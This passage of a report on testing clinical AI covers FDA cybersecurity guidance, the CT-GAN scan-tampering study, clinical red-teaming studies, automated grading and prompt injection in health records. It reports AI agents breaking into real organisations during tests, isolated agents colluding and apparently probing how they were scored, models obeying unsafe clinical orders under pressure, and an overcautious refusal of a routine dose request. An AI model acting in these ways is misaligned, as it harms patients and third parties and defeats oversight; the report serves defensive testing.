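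The FDA accepts internal testers but asks how independent they are of the developers who designed the device. It says that manufacturers may sometimes need third-party testers and should then submit the testers' original report. This is sensible because a manufacturer's summary could leave out unfavorable findings.

Manufacturers should also explain any finding they decided to leave unfixed or fix later. For a delayed repair, the FDA asks which vulnerabilities the future release will address, when it will come out, whether devices sold in the meantime will get it, and how long it will take to reach them. It also recommends further testing at regular intervals after release, for example annually.

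In ordinary software testing, a company may reasonably leave a defect unfixed if it rarely matters. The FDA warns that this reasoning can fail in security testing because someone may be able to exploit the defect and do greater harm. For example, a bug that requires two unlikely conditions may be a minor nuisance in normal use, but an attacker could create both conditions deliberately.

All of this is advice, since "should" in the guidance means that the FDA recommends something but does not require it. Manufacturers can take another approach if it satisfies the law. The binding duties are in section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device security provision enacted in 2022. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly,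 so a device with a USB port meets that condition.

Under section 524B, the manufacturer of a cyber device must:

- submit a plan for monitoring and addressing vulnerabilities after the device is on sale, including a process for disclosing them
- design, develop and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- provide updates on a justified regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks
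- supply a list of the device's software components.

None of these duties mentions penetration testing. But manufacturers still have to provide "reasonable assurance", and the FDA says they should use the documents it recommends to demonstrate it. A manufacturer that submitted no penetration test would have to persuade the FDA that some other evidence was as good, so in practice the recommendation is probably closer to a requirement than the word "should" suggests. The manufacturer arranges the test and the FDA's reviewers read the report, so the reviewers' part of the process resembles a documentation audit.

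The FDA's recommendations don't specify how to run the test. *Validating Medical Device Cybersecurity Through Penetration Testing*, published in 2026 by the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), a public-private partnership between US health agencies and the device industry, is meant to fill this gap. It covers setting the scope, choosing testers, running the test, deciding which weaknesses to fix or accept, and reporting the results to customers and regulators.

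MDIC says that manufacturers previously had to rely on testing firms' own varied methods, with little basis for comparing them. Hospitals face the same problem, because two reports of "no serious weaknesses" may reflect very different amounts of work. FDA staff took part in the working group, but MDIC states that the document is neither FDA guidance nor an FDA endorsement. MDIC's announcement doesn't mention AI, and the document mainly provides a common method for testing connected devices of any kind.

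### The FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) deals with AI directly. It is a draft from January 2025, and the FDA's page marks it "Not for implementation". Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* lists the seven AI risks that the draft asks makers of cyber devices to address:

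- data poisoning, in which someone adds false or altered data
- model inversion or stealing, in which someone infers details from a model or copies it
- model evasion, in which someone crafts an input to deceive the model
- data leakage, which exposes sensitive information
- overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely
- model bias
- performance drift, in which accuracy changes over time.

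The last three can occur without an attacker, and performance evaluations often look for them. The draft treats them as security risks because an attacker can also cause or exploit them. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* gives the example of an attacker manipulating training data to introduce bias. A tester who finds that an image reader misses more tumours in one group of patients would need to know the cause before choosing a repair.

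The list suits image readers better than chatbots, and it omits prompt injection, which later sections cover. This probably reflects the devices the FDA had been seeing, since Chase and colleagues say manufacturers have not widely adopted large language models within medical devices.

The draft was still not final in early October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA made finalising the draft a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The agency also plans to draft advice on generative AI in that period.

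Even so, the draft seems to have influenced the FDA's reviews already. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a "dramatic increase" in the agency's questions about the security of AI devices, including some whose only connection is a USB port. The firm advises companies on FDA submissions and benefits commercially when they are difficult, but it is also well placed to notice the change. It links the questions to the draft and to a 2025 report from AAMI, which writes medical technology standards. The AAMI report describes 15 types of threat to machine-learning devices, and the FDA has recognised it.

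### Clinical AI outside the device rules

These rules and recommendations apply only to products that are legally medical devices. US law excludes some decision-support software from that definition, and on 6 January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance on how it interprets the exclusion.

Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) explains that software must meet four conditions to qualify. Three appear in Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*. The software must not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from monitoring equipment. Its purpose must be to display, analyse or print medical information, and it must support or advise a health professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The fourth is that the professional can understand the basis of the recommendation.

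Image readers fail the first condition, so they remain devices. A tool that searches a chart and shows its sources, like the one at Sentara, probably meets all four. Chase and colleagues class writing visit reports with language models as a clinical operation that isn't directly tied to medical devices, which suggests that many note-writing tools are also outside the rules.

Risk scores are harder to classify. *"Deregulation" On The Menu* says that routine vital signs from separate visits generally don't count as a "pattern", so using them wouldn't by itself make a score fail the first condition. It also says the FDA removed its discussion of urgent decisions from the third condition. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* adds that urgency is now a factor under the fourth, because a hurried clinician is more likely to trust the software without checking. A score that warns of sepsis might therefore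 still be a device.

The exclusion covers advice to professionals, so it doesn't exempt a chatbot for patients, although some consumer products may avoid review under a separate policy on general wellness. The message assistant is a borderline case. A clinician sees its drafts first, which supports the vendor's argument for exclusion, but a tool that puts a specific drug and dose in a queue looks more like a treatment directive. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that a new feature or a single marketing claim can change the legal analysis even if the technology stays the same. A hospital should ask the vendor for its position in writing, and ask again whenever the assistant is given a new tool.

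Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* predicts that the revised policies will allow more AI decision support onto the market without FDA review. The article makes this point mainly about wearables, and it notes that neither of the January documents expressly changes the agency's approach to AI. Even so, the FDA says the most about testing image readers, while many of the tools that read free text, and so are exposed to false statements in notes and messages, fall outside its recommendations. A hospital that wants a penetration test of those tools will usually have to require it in the contract.

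### The 2019 hospital scan test

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known penetration test involving medical images, which shows how a conventional security weakness can defeat both an AI model and the doctors who check it. The team ran two experiments, which news reports tended to merge.

Researchers tested the radiology network of a working hospital, with the hospital's permission but without warning the staff. They attached a small device to the network near a CT scanner and scanned a medical dummy. They could intercept and alter the images as they crossed the hospital's internal network, which did not encrypt them effectively.

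In the second, they used a generative AI model to add signs of lung cancer to some CT scans and remove them from others. Three radiologists then read the scans. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the cases with added signs and found none in 94% of those with signs removed. The researchers then told the radiologists about the manipulation and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. The added cancers still deceived them 60% of the time, and the removals 87%. An AI model for lung cancer screening misread the altered scans every time.

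The first experiment showed that someone who could get into the building could reach the scans at one hospital. The second showed that good forgeries could deceive experts under the study's conditions, but it tested only three radiologists. They saw an unusually high share of altered scans and had no earlier scans or other results that might have made them suspicious. Neither experiment shows how often anyone does this to real patients.

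Image generators have improved a great deal in the seven years since the study, so I doubt that training radiologists to spot forgeries would be a good defence. Hospitals can instead have the scanner add a digital signature to each image and the receiving software check it. The software can then reject an altered scan however convincing it looks. This is a conventional fix, and a penetration tester can check it. It would also protect an image reader that can't recognise forgeries itself.

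### Why a system can pass and still be unsafe

Penetration testers look for ways to do what a system should forbid, but a model can also cause harm when everyone does only what the system allows. Suppose a patient logs in to the portal with her own password and writes that her doctor doubled her blood pressure tablets last week, when he had only said he would consider it. The retrieval software opens the correct chart, the model drafts a reply and requests the double dose, and the refill tool accepts the request because it comes from the assistant's account. A busy clinician then approves it. The patient may faint from the double dose, but a penetration tester would have nothing to report because the passwords, permissions and encryption all worked.

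The FDA's vulnerability tests include misuse and unexpected inputs, and a conscientious manufacturer could test false medical claims under that heading. But it appears next to fuzz testing, so most security engineers would probably take it to mean damaged files and impossible values. The patient's message is an ordinary, plausible sentence, and only someone who knows her treatment could tell it was wrong.

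Models are hard to retest as well as repair. Chase and colleagues explain that engineers can usually reproduce an error in traditional software by running the same code on the same input, then follow the program step by step to find the cause. But a model may give different answers to the same input, and nobody can trace its reasoning that way.

Suppose the vendor changes the assistant's instructions so that it questions any claim about a new dose. A few good answers to the patient's message would be weak evidence that the change worked, just as an auditor's small sample can miss unapproved replies. The tester would need 59 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 5%, and that result would apply only to that message. A few attempts may be enough to test a repaired login page.

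The FDA recognised part of this problem in a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI, on which it requested comments in August 2026 (FDA, 2026). According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper considers it impractical to test every input such a device might receive. It proposes assessing the devices somewhat as medicine assesses clinicians. Manufacturers would first run benchmarks of medical knowledge, communication and safety behaviour, then confirm the device's performance in real or realistic clinical conditions. Most of this would be performance evaluation, although the safety benchmarks could include hostile or misleading cases. The paper is not guidance and does not bind the FDA.

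A conventional penetration test is still useful when the model is unreliable, because it can establish how much damage the model can do. Chase and colleagues recommend giving AI agents no more access to the rest of the system than they need. If the refill tool rejects any strength that differs from the current prescription, the patient's false claim can't put a double dose in the queue, whatever the model writes. A penetration tester can check that limit with conventional methods. Chase and colleagues also recommend manual red teaming, in which experts explore odd behaviour that automated tests would miss.

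### Testing without harming patients

A penetration test can itself endanger patients. The FDA's guidance describes an attack that makes every bedside monitor on a network restart at once, leaving too few staff to watch the patients. A careless tester could cause the same restart by accident. When hospitals share cloud services, a test ordered by one could also endanger patients at others. A ransomware attack on the cloud services of Elekta, a maker of radiotherapy equipment, affected cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities, according to Chase and colleagues.

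Testers should therefore, wherever they can, attack a copy of the system filled with synthetic patients (invented people with realistic records). Using real records would give an intruder a second place to steal them from, probably a less well-guarded one. Synthetic patients also limit the damage if a test reaches a live system. For example, a copy of the refill tool might still be connected to a pharmacy because someone forgot to change one setting, but any request it sent would not be for a real patient.

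A copy never matches the live system exactly. It may have cleaner data, stricter settings or newer software, and testers can't use it to check whether a stranger could walk into the radiology department. Mirsky and colleagues tested a live network for similar reasons but scanned a dummy, a reasonable compromise. When testers must use a live system, they should choose a quiet period, avoid methods that could overload it, and have a clinician on call who knows about the test.

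The rules of engagement should also require testers to stop if they find real patient data where they expected none, if a device being used for care behaves strangely, or if they see signs of an actual intruder. The rules should name one person who can end the test immediately without asking permission. It helps to settle this beforehand because a tester who has just found a way in will be tempted to go further.

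Testers who use AI agents need stronger containment, as two AI companies found in 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations, with the earliest break-in in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

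Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be understanding how the evaluation scored them.

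These evaluations tested the models' own abilities, and a hospital's penetration test would normally be much smaller. But a testing firm that sets an AI agent to attack a copy of the message assistant faces the same basic risk that the agent will find a route out of the copy. The nearest real systems are likely to be the hospital's own. An instruction to stay within scope isn't enough, because an agent may not follow it. The test network should have no connection to the hospital or the internet except those the test requires, and the testers should check this themselves before the agent starts. They should give the agent only accounts that don't work anywhere else, and have someone watch its outgoing traffic while it runs.

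## Red teaming for unsafe clinical answers

Red teamers look for bad answers like the one given to the patient who wrongly wrote that her doctor had doubled her blood pressure tablets. Her message got past every control that a penetration tester checks. In some tests, clinicians write the difficult cases, while in others, software writes or alters them and a second model marks the answers. Nearly all the published tests use a language model on its own, without the health record, connected tools or reviewing clinician it would have in a hospital.

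### How a clinician-led test works

The organisers begin by recruiting mixed teams. Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals for an event led from Stanford University, described in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*. Every table had at least one clinical expert and one computer scientist. The clinicians contributed ethically difficult situations, and the technical participants knew how to phrase requests in ways that tend to expose a model's limits.

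The teams then write realistic cases. Chang and colleagues supplied invented patient notes with the abbreviations and clutter of real ones, so participants could ask complicated questions without writing a record first. They also told participants to leave out hostile commands that nobody would use in real care, such as telling the model to act like a racist doctor. If a model gives biased advice only when told to, a hospital learns little about what its ordinary users will see.

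Next, the organisers run every case on every model under the same conditions, so that differences in settings aren't mistaken for differences between models. Chang and colleagues gave identical prompts to late-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.0, two of the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, and tested GPT-4.0 with and without internet access. They later added the September 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The teams label each failure. At Stanford, they used four categories that the organisers had set before the event: advice that could harm a patient who followed it, exposure of private information, factual error (including hallucination, where a model invents something plausible), and bias. A response could fall into more than one category.

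Clinical reviewers then checked the labels, because people who have spent hours trying to break a model are not neutral judges of whether they succeeded. Two reviewers read each response, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers also marked the faulty passage and added comments. All six reviewers were medical students, so their labels carry less authority than those of experienced specialists, and no clinical ethicist took part.

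Finally, the organisers keep the prompts and labels so that they or others can repeat the test after an update. Chang and colleagues published their prompts and labels. Publishing them lets outsiders check the work, but it also lets developers train their models on the test, so a hospital should keep some of its own cases private.

### Results of the Stanford test

The reviewers judged 303 of the 1,504 responses (20.1%) inappropriate. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate, and the differences between versions were statistically significant.

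| Version | Inappropriate responses out of 376 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97 | 25.8% |
| GPT-4.0 | 62 | 16.5% |
| GPT-4.0 with internet access | 67 | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 20.4% |

OpenAI has released several generations of models since these, so the rates are poor evidence about anything a hospital would buy today. The kinds of failure have probably changed less than the rates.

"Inappropriate" also covered any factual inaccuracy or unwarranted vagueness. The reviewers flagged 71 responses (4.7% of the total) as potentially harmful to a patient who followed them. Treatment plans had the lowest overall failure rate of any task, at 16.1%, but the highest rate of potentially harmful responses, at 7.4% (33 of 448). Judged by the overall rate alone, they would have seemed the safest use of the model.

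Newer versions sometimes did worse. For 81 of the 376 prompts (21.5%), GPT-3.5 gave an appropriate response and at least one later version gave an inappropriate one. The paper's abstract describes this as 21.5% of the responses that were appropriate under GPT-3.5, but there were 279 of those, so the share is 29%. Some of the reversals are probably chance, because a model's answers can vary between runs and a failure by any of the three later versions counted. Still, a vendor that replaces its model should rerun the cases the old one passed as well as those it failed.

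Many of the failures would not show up in an exam, because models often answered a direct question correctly and then complied with a request that broke the same rule. For example, they recognised that nobody should leave a patient's medical information in a public place, but drafted a letter disclosing a cancer diagnosis for delivery to the lobby of the patient's workplace. In another conversation, GPT-3.5, playing a cancer doctor, responded to a relative's threat to sue by saying it would suspend the patient's do-not-resuscitate order for the night.

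Other errors took a long time to verify, such as citations of real articles, with the right authors, journal and year, that did not support the claim. A clinician who checked only that the article existed would have missed this. Readers could notice some of the bias only by comparing responses. For example, the plan after a fall included pain management for a White patient but not for an otherwise identical Black patient.

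The reviewers also counted excessive caution as a failure. GPT-4.0 refused to suggest an antidepressant dose for a 92-year-old woman, a routine request from a prescriber.

### Whether the same failures return

Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues ran a similar exercise before the 2024 Machine Learning for Healthcare conference, then checked whether the failures recurred (*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare*, 2025). They divided 46 participants, 18 of them with a clinical background, into 12 groups and gave each about two hours. Participants could use GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, or two openly available models, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B. The organisers asked them to act as well-meaning clinicians, since most users of a clinical tool want it to work.

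The groups reported 32 prompts that produced a potentially harmful answer. Hallucinations and misread images were the most common problems, with six each. One participant gave GPT-4o the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and it described a significant improvement. Another prompt cast the model as a joint replacement surgeon, and it favoured a knee replacement for a patient whose pain probably came from a nerve in her back. The organisers called this anchoring, because the answer seemed to give too much weight to the surgeon's specialty and too little to the symptoms.

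Two to four months later, they reran the prompts on the original models and on others. Failures recurred on the original model in 27 of 37 attempts. Recurrence on other models varied. GPT-4o reproduced only 4 of 14 failures that participants had found in other models, while Gemini reproduced 16 of 22.

The ten failures that did not recur could reflect changes to the models or variation between answers, and one rerun is not enough to tell which. The workshop's failure rate is also unknown because participants did not record the acceptable answers. Thirty-two failures would be alarming out of 100 questions but much less so out of 2,000.

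### How software alters the cases

A workshop needs many people to produce a few dozen cases, and a fixed set of questions becomes less useful once developers start optimising for it. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) tried to solve both problems by using AI agents as attackers.

To test a model on exam questions, an agent starts with a question the model has answered correctly. It makes a change from a fixed list of six types and puts the altered question to the model. If the model still answers correctly, the agent tries another change or combines several, always starting from the original question so that the case doesn't drift. It stops when the model fails or after five rounds. Some changes affect the clinical content by adding an irrelevant story, a misleading opinion or an impossible measurement. Others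 affect the form of the question, for instance by reversing it or adding options.

The team tested 15 models in four areas and a sixteenth on robustness only. Robustness here means that a model keeps giving good answers when the case changes in ways the model should be able to handle.

| Area | Cases | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, exam questions | 100 per model, all answered correctly at first | A wrong answer within five rounds | Median of 94% |
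| Robustness, open-ended cases | 192, on the six best models | Violating a criterion that the first answer had met | Average of 76% |
| Privacy | 81 | Disclosing protected information or helping someone to | Average of 86% on plain requests |
| Bias | 415 | A different recommendation when only the patient's description or a misleading cue had changed | 81% with misleading cues, 24% with changes of identity |
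| Hallucination | 131 | An error of fact, citation, reasoning or safety, among others | Average of 74% |

The exam result is the most striking, because the same models had a median score of 86% on the unaltered questions. Pan and colleagues conclude that a high score on a fixed benchmark may reflect memorised material. This is plausible, but the 94% also depends heavily on the rules of the test. A model that withstood each attack 60% of the time would still fail 92% of questions over five rounds. The agents also altered only questions the model had already answered correctly, so its score could only fall, and some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Two physicians who checked a sample of the altered questions judged only 86% of those with extra options to be valid, so some answers marked wrong may have been reasonable responses to faulty questions.

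The open-ended cases, which are closer to clinical use, come from HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI with marking criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer sends the patient to an emergency department. The agent altered each of these cases once, and the models still failed about three-quarters of the time. OpenAI's o3 had the best score before the changes, at 42%, but was no more robust than the other five. For a hospital choosing between models, this is arguably more important than the 94%, because the benchmark ranking did not predict which model would best handle a distracting or misleading message.

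The 86% privacy failure rate is for plain, undisguised requests, although the abstract's wording suggests that it resulted from the attacks. Telling the models to follow US and European privacy law reduced the rate to 67%. The agents then attacked the models that had responded best to this warning, using four kinds of disguise, such as presenting a request as kindness to the patient. Together, the disguises raised the average failure rate to 91%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted best but still failed 73% of the time.

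The bias figures need the most careful reading. Adding a single sentence, such as one reporting a senior colleague's opinion, changed the recommendation in 81% of cases. This is a serious weakness, but most people would call it suggestibility rather than bias, and a junior doctor might also defer to a senior colleague. When the agents changed the patient's ethnicity, income, housing or sexual identity, the recommendation changed in 24% of cases. That figure is roughly an upper estimate, because the cases were deliberately written with little clinical detail and the agents chose whichever label they predicted would have the most effect.

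Pan and colleagues took the hallucination prompts unaltered from the Stanford event, selecting those that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had failed. The 74% failure rate on this set shows that many newer models still fail where older ones did, but a similar rate should not be expected on ordinary questions. The paper's separate averages for proprietary models (62.6%) and open ones (72.5%) imply about 67% overall, so the 74% probably includes the paper's correction for grading errors. Models that reason at length before answering failed slightly more often than the others (68.7% against 64.7%) and made more logical errors.

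The paper appeared in July 2026, but the model versions with dates run from August 2024 to June 2025. An automated test can in principle keep up with new releases, but peer review took long enough that the published results describe models at least a year old.

### Who is asking

Whether an answer is unsafe depends partly on who receives it. A nurse who asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller needs a number, but the same answer could harm a patient who asks late at night and may be in danger.

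Corbeil, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models*, built their tests around this difference. The protocol comes from Microsoft and now has the name MedRiskEval. It uses separate questions for patients, clinicians and general users:

- The patient test has 466 questions about dangerous advice, overconfident diagnosis, prescribing without a licence, misinformation and bias.
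- The clinician test has 450 requests that would breach the American Medical Association's code of ethics, such as misusing patients' samples.
- The general tests cover ordinary harmful requests, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and whether answers stick to a source document.

A grader scores each answer in the patient and clinician tests from 1 (a strict refusal) to 5 (most harmful). Corbeil and colleagues treat a score of 2 as safe in the patient test because a worried patient usually needs a careful reply more than a refusal.

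Which model looked safer depended on whether the user was a patient or a clinician. Med42, a version of Llama 3 with extra medical training, scored better than the original on the patient test (2.0 against 2.2, where lower is better) but worse on the clinician test (1.82 against 1.57). A vendor could truthfully report either result. However, the differences are small, and all the models tested were small ones that few hospitals would use for this work. GPT-4o also wrote the patient questions, which are probably tidier than the messages patients send, even though people reviewed every question.

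The message assistant needs both tests because clinicians use it to draft messages that patients read. A draft might state a dose in a way that the clinician understands but the patient would misread.

Patients use ChatGPT Health directly. It launched in January 2026, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai researchers raise safety concerns about ChatGPT Health* describes an independent evaluation published the following month. Researchers wrote 60 scenarios and ran each in 16 versions, varying details such as race, gender and lack of insurance. Three physicians had set the correct level of urgency beforehand. The chatbot recognised clear emergencies such as strokes, but it underestimated the urgency of more than half the cases that needed emergency care. In one asthma case, it noted early signs of respiratory failure but did not recommend immediate treatment.

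The chatbot's suicide-risk alerts were also inconsistent. They sometimes appeared in lower-risk conversations and failed to appear when a user described a specific plan. The study falls between performance evaluation and red teaming because the researchers systematically varied the patients' circumstances but did not try to deceive the chatbot. It is also a rare published test of a health product launched in 2026, as most of the clinical red-teaming literature still covers models from 2025 or earlier.

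### Behind a high average

Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, scored 11 models on 690 scenarios covering nine areas, from clinical accuracy to privacy and ethics. The team drew the scenarios at random from 1,500 written by three clinicians. Many included a realistic complication, such as missing context or conflicting details. All the authors work for John Snow Labs, which sells medical language models, so they have a commercial interest in how the field measures safety.

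Average scores ranged from 0.791 to 0.984 out of 1, with most models above 0.92. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored zero on at least one scenario, while GPT-4o averaged 0.948 and never scored below 0.47. A buyer worried about the worst case might therefore choose GPT-4o despite its lower average.

Feier and colleagues argue for the second approach, because one missed emergency can outweigh many good answers. They are right that the average hides such a failure. However, the lowest of 690 scores may come from a single unlucky answer that the model would not repeat, so it is a weak basis for a decision. Rerunning the worst scenarios many times and having a clinician read the results would be more informative.

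These scores differ enormously from those of Pan and colleagues, even though both teams tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro and altered their cases to make them harder. Most of the gap probably comes from the test designs, and neither figure is a model's "true" failure rate. Feier's team set the changes in advance and gave partial credit on seven dimensions, while Pan's test gave no partial credit and let its agents keep attacking an exam question until the model failed.

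Tests on less hostile material give different failure rates. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports that 31 models answered questions from 100 real primary care consultations and made severely harmful recommendations in up to 22.2% of cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial of a decision-support tool in which experts rated 4.2% of 1,000 outputs as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Those outputs came from encounters where the tool had raised its most serious alert, so they were not a sample of everything it wrote. A vendor that quotes a failure rate should therefore state how it chose the cases, how many attempts it allowed and what it counted as a failure.

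### Marking the answers by machine

An automated grader is a model that decides whether another model's answer counts as a failure. Not every test needs one. For exam questions, Pan and colleagues simply compared the chosen option with the answer key. Free text requires judgement, so they checked their graders against physicians:

| Task | Grader's agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|
| Open-ended HealthBench cases | 95.9% (189 of 197) |
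| Privacy breaches | 93.0% (186 of 200) |
| Hallucinations | 81.9% (of 260) |

The privacy figure is less impressive than it looks. If 86% of the sampled responses were breaches, the same rate as among the plain requests, a grader that marked every response as a breach would have agreed with the physicians 86% of the time. The same approach would have scored about 50% on the hallucination set, which was almost evenly balanced. On that set, the grader missed roughly one in six bad answers, and about one in five of the responses it flagged were flagged wrongly.

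Changing the grader can change the result. Pan and colleagues repeated the grading with Claude models and measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two graders agreed closely on privacy (0.905). On hallucinations, agreement with the physicians' labels was 0.638 for the original grader but only 0.369 for the Claude version. A developer that tried several graders and reported only the most favourable result could make the same product look considerably safer.

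Graders can also make the same mistakes as the models they grade. Feier's team used GPT-5 to grade a group of models that included GPT-5 itself, which came second. Clinicians reviewed about 10% of all outputs, including the high-risk scenarios. They found the grader had given too much credit to kindly worded answers that left out a necessary safety step in cases involving suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions. This error is worrying because the same wording could reassure a patient.

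A simpler grader searches for risky phrases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses this method and reports that it can miss subtle unsafe advice and overstate the risk in harmless contexts. For example, a draft that tells a patient with chest pain to book an appointment next week may contain no risky phrases.

Human graders make mistakes too, and their errors carry over into any automated grader calibrated against them. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a Nigerian study, found only moderate agreement among raters on the safety of health advice (kappa 0.44 to 0.50). In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, the raters could tell which system had written an answer, which might have swayed them, so the paper treats scores from a grader calibrated on those raters as supporting evidence only.

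By contrast, the two physicians who checked Pan's privacy cases agreed almost perfectly (0.952). They had a narrower question to answer, whether a response disclosed protected information. Test designers can often get better labels by replacing "Is this answer safe?" with a specific question such as "Does it tell the patient to call an ambulance?", but they will then miss every other way an answer could be dangerous.

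### Clinicians and automation compared

Clinicians' clearest advantage is realism. They know which shortcuts colleagues take, what a rushed note looks like and which requests from relatives are hard to refuse. Someone designing software to alter exam questions would probably not think of submitting the same X-ray twice. But clinicians at a workshop know they are trying to make the model fail, and their specialties limit what they think of. Balazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that many specialties had no representative.

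Automation allows more tests, but only within the limits its designers set. Pan and colleagues scored more than 100,000 small tasks, and their agents can test a new model without anyone writing new questions. However, the rules of the robustness test restrict the agents to six listed types of attack, so they cannot invent new ones. Pan and colleagues accept that developers could learn to defend against those six. A model with those defenses would pass the test but might remain just as vulnerable to other types of attack.

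The difference in labour is large. The 2024 workshop used about 92 hours of participants' time to find 32 failing prompts, or nearly three hours per prompt, before the organisers had sorted or rerun anything. If a physician spent two minutes on each of Pan's 100,000 tasks, the marking alone would take more than 3,300 hours, which no hospital will pay for after every update.

Clinicians make fewer grading errors than machines on questions of judgement, such as whether a warm reply has left out something vital. For narrow checks repeated thousands of times, a validated machine is probably good enough, and fatigue won't affect it.

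These strengths complement each other fairly well, and the better projects already combine them. Pan's hallucination test depends on prompts that people wrote at Stanford, and Feier's clinicians wrote the scenarios and then corrected the automated grading. For the message assistant, a hospital could ask a pharmacist, a nurse and a family doctor to spend an afternoon writing 50 difficult messages, then use software to produce variations and rerun them after each update. Clinicians should read a random sample of the answers the grader passed, as well as those it failed, to find dangerous answers that it accepted.

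### A partial repair

Once a red team has found a failure, the easiest response is to change the model's instructions. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai measured how much this helps in a study published in *Communications Medicine* on 26 September 2026. In *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that brief safety reminders cut potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 models, and that 19 of the 20 improved.

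The researchers gave each model a clinical case with an instruction that conflicted with the patient's safety, then asked it to choose one of four actions. UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices* gives the example of an instruction to skip recommended follow-up blood tests to reduce workload. Some versions presented the instruction as urgent or as an order from a supervisor. The reminders, worded three ways, encouraged the model to verify an instruction that conflicted with safety or refer the matter to someone else.

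Social pressure seems to be a large part of the problem. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites what appears to be the same research as finding that pressure raised the rate of harmful decisions from 9.6% to 16%. A model may therefore know enough medicine to reject an instruction but follow it anyway, and a test of medical knowledge would not detect this.

The experiment produced more than 10 million responses, but they came from only 601 cases. Of those, 501 were variants of 50 templates, and the other 100 came from real hospital records. The number of responses makes the average precise for these cases, but it doesn't make the cases more representative of medicine. Accounts differ on which models were tested. Nordqvist describes them as open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, whereas *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, apparently an earlier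 version of the paper, lists proprietary and clinically tuned models as well. A hospital should check whether its own model was among them before it relies on the result.

About six in ten of the harmful choices remained after the reminder. When the researchers ran the same case ten times, the model chose the same category of action every time in only 80.4% of the groups of ten runs. In some of the other groups, it switched between safe and harmful choices. The researchers call the work a proof of concept and say that it does not estimate the risk in deployed systems. An earlier Mount Sinai study, described in Medical Economics (2025), similarly found that cautionary instructions reduced but did not eliminate models' tendency to repeat false medical details from a prompt.

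The vendor of the message assistant should try adding a reminder, since this takes very little effort. The hospital should then rerun its saved cases along with a set of harmless requests, because users will soon get annoyed and ignore an assistant that refers every routine refill to a doctor. Even with both steps, the refill tool still needs a fixed limit on the strengths it will accept.

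## Testing resistance to deliberate manipulation

The harmful instructions in the Mount Sinai study were written openly in the case, where a careful reader would have noticed them. Prompt injection exploits the way language models process text. An attacker can hide an instruction in a document that nobody expects to contain one, and reword it until the model follows it.

### Why a model mistakes data for instructions

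When the message assistant drafts a reply, its software joins the vendor's instructions, the patient's message and the retrieved parts of the record into one long text, which the model uses to write its answer. Markers show where each part came from, and developers train models to give the vendor's instructions priority. But this priority is a learned tendency, so a model can follow instructions in the message or record instead. Language models have no separation as firm as the one in databases, where engineers largely solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that the software never runs a patient's surname as a command.

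Malicious instructions would be hard to separate from the rest of a health record, because records are full of legitimate instructions. A discharge letter may ask the family doctor to repeat a potassium test in a week, and a good assistant should mention this. An attacker only has to write something that resembles such a request. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) calls prompt injection a likely fundamental problem of these models that is not easily fixed, since a manipulated model is following the instructions it received.

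### Routes into a clinical system

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
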